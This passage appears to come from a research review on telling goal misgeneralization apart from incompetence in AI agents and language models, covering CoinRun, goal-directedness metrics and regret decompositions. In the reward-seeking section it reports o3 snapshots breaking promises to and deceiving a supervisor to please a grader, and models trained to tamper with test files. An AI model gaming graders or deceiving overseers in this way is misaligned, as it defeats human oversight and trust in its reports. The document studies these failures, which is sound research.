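Shah and colleagues add a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They call a model capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, its behaviour there is not consistent with that task, and its behaviour is consistent with some other one. (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* builds competence in differently, through causal models: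 in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) the agent is robustly capable at a substitute goal and very poor at the intended one.)

The extra condition can change how a failure is classified. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognize it elsewhere. Suppose such an agent runs smoothly to the wall because it doesn't recognize the moved coin. By Langosco and colleagues' rule, this is goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts purposefully and earns little reward. By Shah and colleagues' rule, the same behavior is goal misgeneralization if tuning the agent on a few levels with moved coins is enough to correct it, but capability misgeneralization if the agent has to learn about coins almost from nothing.

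Shah and colleagues describe the definition as provisional, and it doesn't specify how quick "quickly" is. They admit that it is hard to say what a system can be quickly tuned to do, even for a toy assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and night travel. They assume that a tuner may set the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive itinerary, but not the one with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that. In a neural network, nobody can read off which such weights are available, and tuning might teach the network a new skill instead of revealing one it already had.

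In their clearest experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

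For contrast, Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The comparison is useful because both tests used the same network and differed only in how its surroundings changed. Following the anti-expert requires working vision and navigation, which the agent lost when its view was flipped.

A language-model example comes closer to satisfying the condition about the intended task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. When the user replied "6", it answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the redundant question. The behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question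 before answering.

Wrong goals can also come in degrees. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, in which the monsters were often gone. The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but its behavior fell between what an agent that always preferred shields would do and what an agent trained on the long episodes did, which was the benchmark for good play. A rule that returns only "goal failure" or "capability failure" does not fit such a case well.

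The researchers built most of these examples themselves, and they say such examples show little about how often the failure happens. The agent that followed the anti-expert is an exception, because they found it in a system that others had built for a different purpose.

### Experiments that pull candidate goals apart

Once an agent seems to be pursuing a goal, a good experiment can narrow down which goal it is. Langosco and colleagues considered two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". These would lead to different behavior only if the agent could get past the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

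They also examined the two parts of the agent, an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor learns to make moves that the critic rates highly. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

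The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues treat this mismatch as a further source of goal misgeneralization. One could also call it incompetence, because the actor is supposed to seek high estimates from the critic but walks away from the highest one. The same steps are flawless if the actor's goal is to move right. The experiment rules out the wall as the actor's goal, but it does not settle whether to judge the actor's competence by the critic's estimates or by how well it moves right.

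The same researchers used a maze to test whether an agent followed colour or shape. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Neither object had a fixed position, so the agent could not have been relying on location.

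To study this apparent preference for colour over shape, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and evaluated them on over 10 million episodes. They found that the agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed used in training could change what an agent preferred. "Seeks yellow things" therefore describes the proxy too broadly, and a result from one trained agent may not hold for another.

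Retraining agents on changed data gives a different kind of evidence. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents were much better at going for it in the test levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level would seek it anywhere in the level. This kind of network can therefore learn to recognize and reach a moved coin after a small change to the training data, which makes a pure lack of ability a less likely explanation for the original failure. But these are new agents with different training, and their success does not prove that the original agent could already have found the coin. Larger changes to the training data are also sometimes needed. In a maze where the cheese had always been in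 the top right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun will still bump into it at times, so both groups compared the scores with what happens when the coin is invisible. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned almost the same reward either way, which suggests that it was getting its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so their agents may have had a slight tendency to move towards it.

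Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal failures on the test levels. The first count shows that the agents could play the normal game, but it does not give the rate of capability failures in the new levels, which one would want for comparing the two kinds of failure there.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

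MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps us predict its behavior. The score measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by supposing that it pursues a utility function U (the counterpart of a reward function) than by supposing that it acts at random.

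The prediction has to allow for clumsy agents. For each level of expected utility that any policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Call the set of these policies Π_U. It runs from the worst possible performance at U to the best. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the score of whichever member of the set predicts the actual policy π best:

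MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The sum is over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what happens when π acts. The second logarithm subtracts what a random guess would achieve.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes to the correct side 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the correct side 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess averages ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for getting cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two options. Doubling every utility leaves MEG unchanged, and a system that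 cannot affect the utility has an MEG of 0.

In the coin example, MEG can be computed using only the levels in which the coin has moved, where a policy can run to the end, stop at the coin or freeze. Policy A always runs to the end, so its MEG for "run right" is ln 3, or about 1.10, the maximum. Policy B always freezes. Knowing that B never reaches the right-hand end leaves two of the three options, so its MEG for "run right" is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The score separates the two policies, but it is still positive for B, which never achieves the goal.

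This happens because a policy that minimizes a utility function can have as high an MEG as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and say that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random. With that change, B scores −0.41.

When nobody knows the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a whole class of them. This can again credit an agent with a contrived goal. If the class contains every utility function over the agent's final position, one of them rewards stopping where B stops. B maximizes that function and scores 1.10, the same as A. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they measure goal-directedness only towards other variables, such as states of the environment. This does not help in the coin example, because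 the final position reveals the action.

A low MEG for the intended goal and a high MEG for some unknown goal do not establish misgeneralization, because policies that are optimal for the intended goal can show the same pattern. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports an example from a small grid with a cliff and a crosswind. The experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to as many as four, and examined policies that were optimal for each version. MEG for the true reward fell as the task got easier, since doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of pursuing the goal. MEG for an unknown goal stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they were pursuing those squares in particular.

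Computing MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, which may well be intractable for large problems. The score depends on which situations the policy encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

Xu and Rivera try a cheaper route. They generate some policies by picking them at random and others by picking a random reward function and solving for a nearly optimal policy. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probabilities under two such procedures, and train a classifier to estimate it. In small artificial environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy takes actions that leave it where it is. Policies that do so less, and that can reach more states, rate as more goal-directed. A frozen policy like B would presumably rate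 low, which is the answer one wants. But the classifier gives no indication of which goal a policy has. It would not separate A, which runs past the coin, from C, which collects it. (Work that measures goal-directedness relative to what a system is capable of goes a step further, and bears on whether one can split a shortfall into parts.)

### Changing what a language model believes

With a language model, researchers often cannot separate two possible goals by moving an object such as a coin. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is to please whatever grades its answers, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates these goals by changing what the model believes about the grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to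 the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognize that it is being tested. The researchers instead train it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat the claim as fact. The documents never show an AI acting on the claim, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

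A single belief turned out not to be enough. In early trials the researchers used a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and taught it that European law prefers a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore gives two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants some feature f, such as double quotation marks, while a developer or user D wants the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. With R for the rate at which the feature appears in the output, the measure is

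R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

A large positive gap means that the model's choices favor the grader. Comparisons across tasks use the log-odds of the rates, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the correct authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader, but this was one of only three cases in which they knew the right answer.

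They then examined four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader's stylistic preferences, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late snapshots, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. The growth was smaller and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

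In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then cannot complete its task without the tool. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they described the reverse. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

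This design deals with incompetence better than most. The late snapshot could either keep a promise or break it to finish the job, and its choice depended on the documents. Inability to be honest can't explain one copy's 87% rate of dishonesty, because the other copy was honest in 91% of cases. In both conditions, the model mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, against the leadership's wishes.

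The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded a version of gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests, and the model had learned to tamper with the test files. On one stylistic feature, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training raised the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the independent impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly.

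The measurement itself also depends on competence. A model that shows no gap may be indifferent to the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues say that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous for this reason, and they found that models did not always use the implanted facts in more complex tasks. The gap's growth during o3's training could in principle mean that later snapshots absorb documents better. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The flat results for other pairs of authorities support their conclusion, since better recall should have widened those gaps too if the model had cared about those authorities.

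The test has other limits. The evidence about growth comes from one training run. A model that values the grader's approval for its own sake would get the same score as one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The measure covers only the authorities the researchers thought to include, so it also relies on a list of suspected goals. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, a model that satisfies it is a case of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization.

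These results bear on an objection to the whole field, made in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it went on gathering keys long after it had enough. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The o3 snapshots are not simple systems, and in one published transcript the model states that the leadership forbids breaking commitments and that it is about to deceive the supervisor, then does so. The researchers picked that transcript for effect, but it shows that a model can describe the intended behaviour and still not follow it. It does not answer the paper's larger point, that no known example comes close to a catastrophic pursuit of the wrong goal, because it shows only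 a broken promise in a coding test.

### When a wrong goal damages competence

All of these tests assume that goals and capabilities can fail separately. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that in realistic settings a wrong goal often brings a failure of capability with it. Her example is a program trained to judge skin tumours from photographs in which malignant ones tended to appear beside a ruler, so it learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A doctor would call it a bad classifier because it fails to detect malignancy competently on more varied photographs.

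Shah and colleagues list the same program as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the wrong goal and the detection of image features as the surviving capability. Both descriptions are accurate, because the program is good at finding rulers and bad at finding cancer, and whether it counts as competent depends on which skill is meant. Their condition about quick tuning might decide between the two descriptions if someone tuned the program on a few images of malignant tumours without rulers and measured how fast it adapted.

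Hadshar concludes that cases where a wrong goal is hard to tell from incompetence are also less dangerous, because a system whose wrong goal makes it visibly bad at its job is unlikely to reach users. All the examples she found in 2023 came from demonstrations, not from systems in use. This is somewhat reassuring about crude proxies such as rulers, provided someone tests the system on varied data before release. It is less reassuring about a model that behaves well whenever it predicts that a grader will check.

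Hadshar stresses that researchers observe only behaviour, so they cannot show that a system has learned a goal at all. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, told Hadshar's project that goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish, and that a proper diagnosis would need better tools for examining the inside of a network.

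The key-gathering agent shows that a wrong goal and incompetence can occur in the same run. The game displays the keys the agent has already collected in a corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent mistook these for keys it could still pick up and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Counting the chests it opened would show only that it did poorly, and counting the keys it gathered would understate how persistently it pursued them.

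In agents that plan, goal and capability failures may inherently overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose intermediate targets and then judge whether they can reach them. Judging a target takes capability, because the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there. An agent that judges badly will favour targets it should have rejected, and so head for the wrong place. Better judgment therefore reduces both failures at once, so a higher score after such a fix does not show how much of the earlier loss came from each.

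## Can a shortfall be split into a competence part and a goal part?

Once someone has named the proxy goal, simple arithmetic splits a shortfall exactly. Write V^R(π) for the average return of a policy π on the target distribution, scored by the intended goal R. Let π_R be the best policy for the intended goal and π_R̃ the best policy for the proxy. The regret of π is then

V^R(π_R) − V^R(π) = [V^R(π_R) − V^R(π_R̃)] + [V^R(π_R̃) − V^R(π)]

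The term V^R(π_R̃) is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. The first bracket is the goal part, the loss that even a flawless agent would incur by pursuing the proxy. The second bracket is the competence part, the additional loss this agent incurs by pursuing the proxy imperfectly. This is an elementary identity and not a published theorem.

Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns 0.5, and the actual agent earns 0.4. The agent's regret is 0.6, of which 0.5 is the goal part (1 − 0.5) and 0.1 is the competence part (0.5 − 0.4). Making the agent perfectly competent without changing its goal would recover only 0.1.

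The competence part can also be negative. Suppose the proxy leads into a trap worth −1, but the agent gets lost on the way in a fifth of the levels and earns 0 there. Its average return is −0.8. If the best policy still earns 1, the regret is 1.8, with a goal part of 2 and a competence part of −0.2. The competence part is negative because getting lost keeps the agent out of the trap, so improving its navigation would lower its return. The goal part is 111% of the regret, so the two parts can't be read as percentages of blame.

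The identity holds for any proxy, including one that the agent does not pursue. In the coin example, an agent that always runs right earns 0.5, and so does policy B, which freezes when the coin has moved. With "run right" as the proxy, B's regret has a goal part of 0.5 and a competence part of 0, the same as A's. This diagnosis is wrong because B does not run right in the levels where the coin has moved. Before using the split to diagnose a failure, someone has to show that the agent pursues the proxy, for instance by measuring its proxy return.

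A proxy may also have several best policies. If two equally quick routes lead to the wall and a moved coin lies on one of them, an agent whose only goal is to reach the wall can take either. The goal part in the coin example could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on the route.

### A bound with two terms

Another way to separate the two is to measure competence by the proxy's own standard. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two scores that any policy can have:

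Δ = sup over π of |V^R(π) − V^R̃(π)|

Switching from one goal to the other changes any policy's score by at most Δ. So V^R(π_R) is at most V^R̃(π_R) + Δ, and V^R(π) is at least V^R̃(π) − Δ. Subtracting gives

V^R(π_R) − V^R(π) ≤ V^R̃(π_R) − V^R̃(π) + 2Δ

The best policy for the intended goal can't beat the best policy for the proxy at the proxy. The difference on the right is therefore at most the regret under the proxy, and

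G^R(π) ≤ G^R̃(π) + 2Δ

This derivation is also elementary. One term measures skill at the proxy and the other measures how far apart the goals are, but their sum is only an upper bound on regret, and often a loose one. In the coin example, with 1 point for success at either goal, Δ is 0.5. The bound is 1 for policy A, whose regret is 0.5. For policy B the bound is 1.5, which is more than any policy can lose.

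In the trap example, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for entering the trap and 0 otherwise. The agent's regret under the proxy is 0.2 and Δ is 2, so the bound is 4.2. If the agent stops getting lost, its regret under the intended goal rises from 1.8 to 2, but the bound falls to 4, which would look like an improvement to someone who watched only the bound.

Δ also depends on units. Multiplying every proxy reward by ten leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged but can make Δ much larger. (Distances between reward functions that allow for this, and that come with regret guarantees, belong to the later question of what a better theory needs.)

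### Any behaviour fits any goal

The exact split can give opposite results for the same agent, depending on the choice of R̃. If R̃ is the intended goal itself, the goal part is 0 and the whole shortfall is due to incompetence. If R̃ rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did, the agent performs perfectly under R̃, so the competence part is 0 and the whole shortfall is due to the goal. A sensible proxy usually lies between these extremes, and ideally we could identify it from the agent's behaviour.

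Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we cannot separate an agent's competence from its goals by observing its behaviour alone. They considered an AI that tries to learn a person's values by watching what the person does, but the proof does not require the policy to be a person's. They describe the person by a planner-reward pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

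The observer in this set-up knows the environment and the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add no information. Behaviour still rules out no reward function, because for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives.

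They single out three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair describes |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π for every reward function | 0 everywhere | An agent with habits and no wants |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | A perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | A perfectly irrational agent that dislikes everything it does |

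Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, gives no strong reason to exclude the three degenerate pairs. Most people would reject them as contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual way to make that objection precise. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. In the simplest pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly.

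The same reasoning applies to an agent with the opposite goal. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the description. A competent coin-seeker and an agent that wants to avoid coins but is as bad as possible at avoiding them therefore have descriptions of nearly the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

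This conjecture is weaker than the theorem. Showing that a reasonable account is complicated does not establish it, because any full description of complicated behaviour is long. If a few wants and a set of biases generate the behaviour, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. A strict preference for the shortest program would then select the right pair, though perhaps by only a few bits. More data on behaviour would never widen that margin, because all the pairs that fit predict the same behaviour.

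The theorem implies that two accounts fit policy A's behaviour equally well. A may be a skilled runner whose goal is to reach the wall, or its goal may be to get coins, with a planner that can't take account of a coin in an unfamiliar place. Testing A in more levels does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how A behaves in every level.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

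In the discussion under Mikulik's post on two-dimensional robustness, one reader asked why anyone should prefer two axes to one if the theorem means a policy can't be decomposed into a planner and a reward. A commenter replied that the theorem rules out decomposing behaviour only when no further assumptions are made, and that people routinely have further information. For example, they can often tell whether a failure comes from limited capability by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompting.

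The same commenter gives the example of robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard, and the robot may do badly as a result. An observer who assumed that the robot plans perfectly would infer the wrong reward function. The engineers know that the search failed, because they specified the reward by hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that something has to be added. They call it a normative assumption. It specifies which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation can't supply it. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The prior over goals in the agents-and-devices model has the same role.

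Fine-tuning provides evidence that the theorem leaves out, because two networks with identical policies can respond differently to the same ten training examples. We still have to interpret the response, since the tuning might have taught the network a skill instead of revealing one it already had.

Economists face a similar problem when they study human choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decision-maker by a discount factor, a reward function and beliefs about how actions change the world. Many combinations of these produce the same behaviour, and a mistaken belief can look like an unusual desire. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as with a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. We can safely assume a player wants to win, but in suspected goal misgeneralization the goal is in doubt, so we would have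 to establish the system's beliefs and abilities before inferring its goal.

Another reader of Mikulik's post, William_S, proposed a way to measure competence that relies less on human judgment. An evaluator infers a reward function from what the system does in the new setting, then counts the training steps a fresh system needs to do as well on that reward as the original. The more steps this takes, the more capable the original system is judged to be.

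The difficulty begins with inferring the reward from behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that this requires a model of how the two are related. The most common models assume that the agent is optimal or departs from optimality in a particular random way, so an incompetent agent may not fit any of them.

William_S's proposal can sometimes score competence correctly even when the inferred reward is wrong. Suppose the inferred reward for policy B is "stand still when the coin has moved". A fresh system would learn to stand still almost at once, so B would correctly get a low competence score in those levels. Running past obstacles to the wall takes longer to learn, so A would score higher. But an agent that twitches in a long, intricate pattern could score too high, because matching the pattern could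 take a lot of training even though it achieves nothing. The amount of training needed also depends on the learning algorithm, and it doesn't measure how much intended return the agent lost because of its goal.

### When goal and skill are separate parts

Some systems have separate parts for predicting the world and for judging outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent uses the transition model to predict where several courses of action would lead, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

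In such an agent, a poor transition model causes capability misgeneralization and a biased reward model causes goal misgeneralization. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but Ngo and colleagues point out that it could make goal misgeneralization worse, just as better jumping would in CoinRun.

Separate models also allow an experiment that is impossible with behaviour alone. Engineers could replace the reward model with the intended reward, or the transition model with an accurate simulator, and measure the return each time. For the trap example, and assuming that the agent gets lost equally often whatever its goal, the four average returns would be:

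| | Accurate transition model | Transition model that gets the agent lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 1 | 0.8 |
| Proxy reward | −1 | −0.8 |

The agent's return starts at −0.8. Repairing the transition model first lowers the return to −1, and then repairing the reward model raises it to 1, so the competence part is −0.2 and the goal part is 2, as in the exact split. Repairing the reward model first raises the return to 0.8, and then repairing the transition model raises it to 1, so the goal part is 1.6 and the competence part is 0.2.

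Both calculations are correct, and each totals 1.8. They differ because better navigation raises the return by 0.2 for an agent with the intended goal and lowers it by 0.2 for an agent with the proxy. Averaging the two orders gives a goal part of 1.8 and a competence part of 0, but averaging is a convention for dividing the interaction between the two parts. So even complete access to the system's goal and skill does not give a unique split. The table of four returns is more useful than any single pair of numbers because it shows how each repair would change the return.

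Real planners are harder to split this way. PlaNet, a 2018 agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an example, has a third learned component, which estimates the current state from the agent's observations. The transition model and the reward model both depend on that estimate. If it omits the coin's position, the reward model can't assign higher reward to reaching the coin and the transition model can't predict when the agent will reach it, so a single defect causes errors in both models. Many other systems consist of one network with no labelled reward model. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far such networks plan towards internally represented goals.

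### How much of its ability does a system use?

In the table of four returns, the figure of 0.8 is what the agent would earn if it applied its actual skills to the intended goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate the corresponding figure for language models by testing their skills separately. They define goal-directedness as

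GD = [V(π) − V(π₀)] / [V(π_c) − V(π₀)]

Here V is the expected return on the given task, π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ chooses actions at random. π_c is the best policy that the model's capabilities, c, allow. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the capabilities.

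Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. In this invented example, a random pair averages 15 cm, the best pair 18 cm, and a model that used its measuring skill fully would average 17.6 cm. If the model actually averages 16.3 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.3 − 15)/(17.6 − 15), or 0.5. Of the 1.7 cm shortfall from the best pair, 0.4 cm comes from limited ability and 1.3 cm from ability the model didn't use.

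The experiments used Blocksworld, a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers was their estimate of V(π_c).

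A harder task was to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. Separate tests measured whether a model could think of the possible arrangements, calculate their heights and pick the best one. In other versions, the model had to build the towers while random disturbances and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted it. The hardest version also made the measurements noisy.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their ability.

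The goal-directedness score differed from task performance. No model built the two towers perfectly under disturbance, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness there because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that skill was tested alone, but they were no better than the others at the whole task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block task, but they stayed far below what its skills predicted.

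The shortfall might instead arise because models get worse as a conversation grows longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did deteriorate in some cases.

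These results date from March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The method may still be useful for newer systems, but the 2025 scores are weak evidence about them.

Unused ability can also have causes other than a wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model uses its abilities toward the goal in its prompt, and do not look for another goal it might be pursuing. They mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement. A model might also have each skill separately but be poor at combining them. In the coin example, if separate tests showed that A and B could both reach a moved coin when asked to do only that, they would have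 the same unused ability and the same score, even though one runs to the wall and the other freezes.

The estimate of ability also depends on the model's effort in the separate tests. If the model holds back there, the estimate is too low, and some of its unused ability is counted as inability.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to more recent models and a more serious task. It tested models' replies to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis against criteria that clinicians had revised and approved, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service. An answer that leaves something out looks the same whether the model could not supply it or did not think it belonged there. When a model failed a criterion, the researchers therefore showed the model its own reply and one that met the criterion. They first asked which was the better message, without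 showing the criterion. Separately, they showed the criterion and asked which reply met it.

The tests covered 22 models and 3,922 failed criteria. Weighted by importance, 85.0% of the shortfall came from criteria where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it the better message. Only 4.1% came from cases where the model could not tell the replies apart even when shown the criterion. Models also often defended their omissions. When practical resources were missing, the models explicitly endorsed the omission in 39.4% of their explanations.

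The 85% and 4% figures are not reliable estimates of how often the goal was wrong and how often the model was incompetent. Recognizing a good reply is easier than writing one. When Rein and colleagues gave models their own account of what a reply lacked, the models wrote one that met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Some of the preference also concerned the particular reply. Replacing it with another model's reply that met the same criterion raised the share of cases in which models preferred the alternative from 10.4% to 34.0%. Rein and colleagues therefore treat 85% as an upper limit on real disagreement with the criteria, and they leave open whether the models or the clinicians are right.

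### Splitting errors statistically

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors according to whether a model repeats them. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and use a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. If the correct answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its squared error is 9, all from bias. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared error is also 9, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

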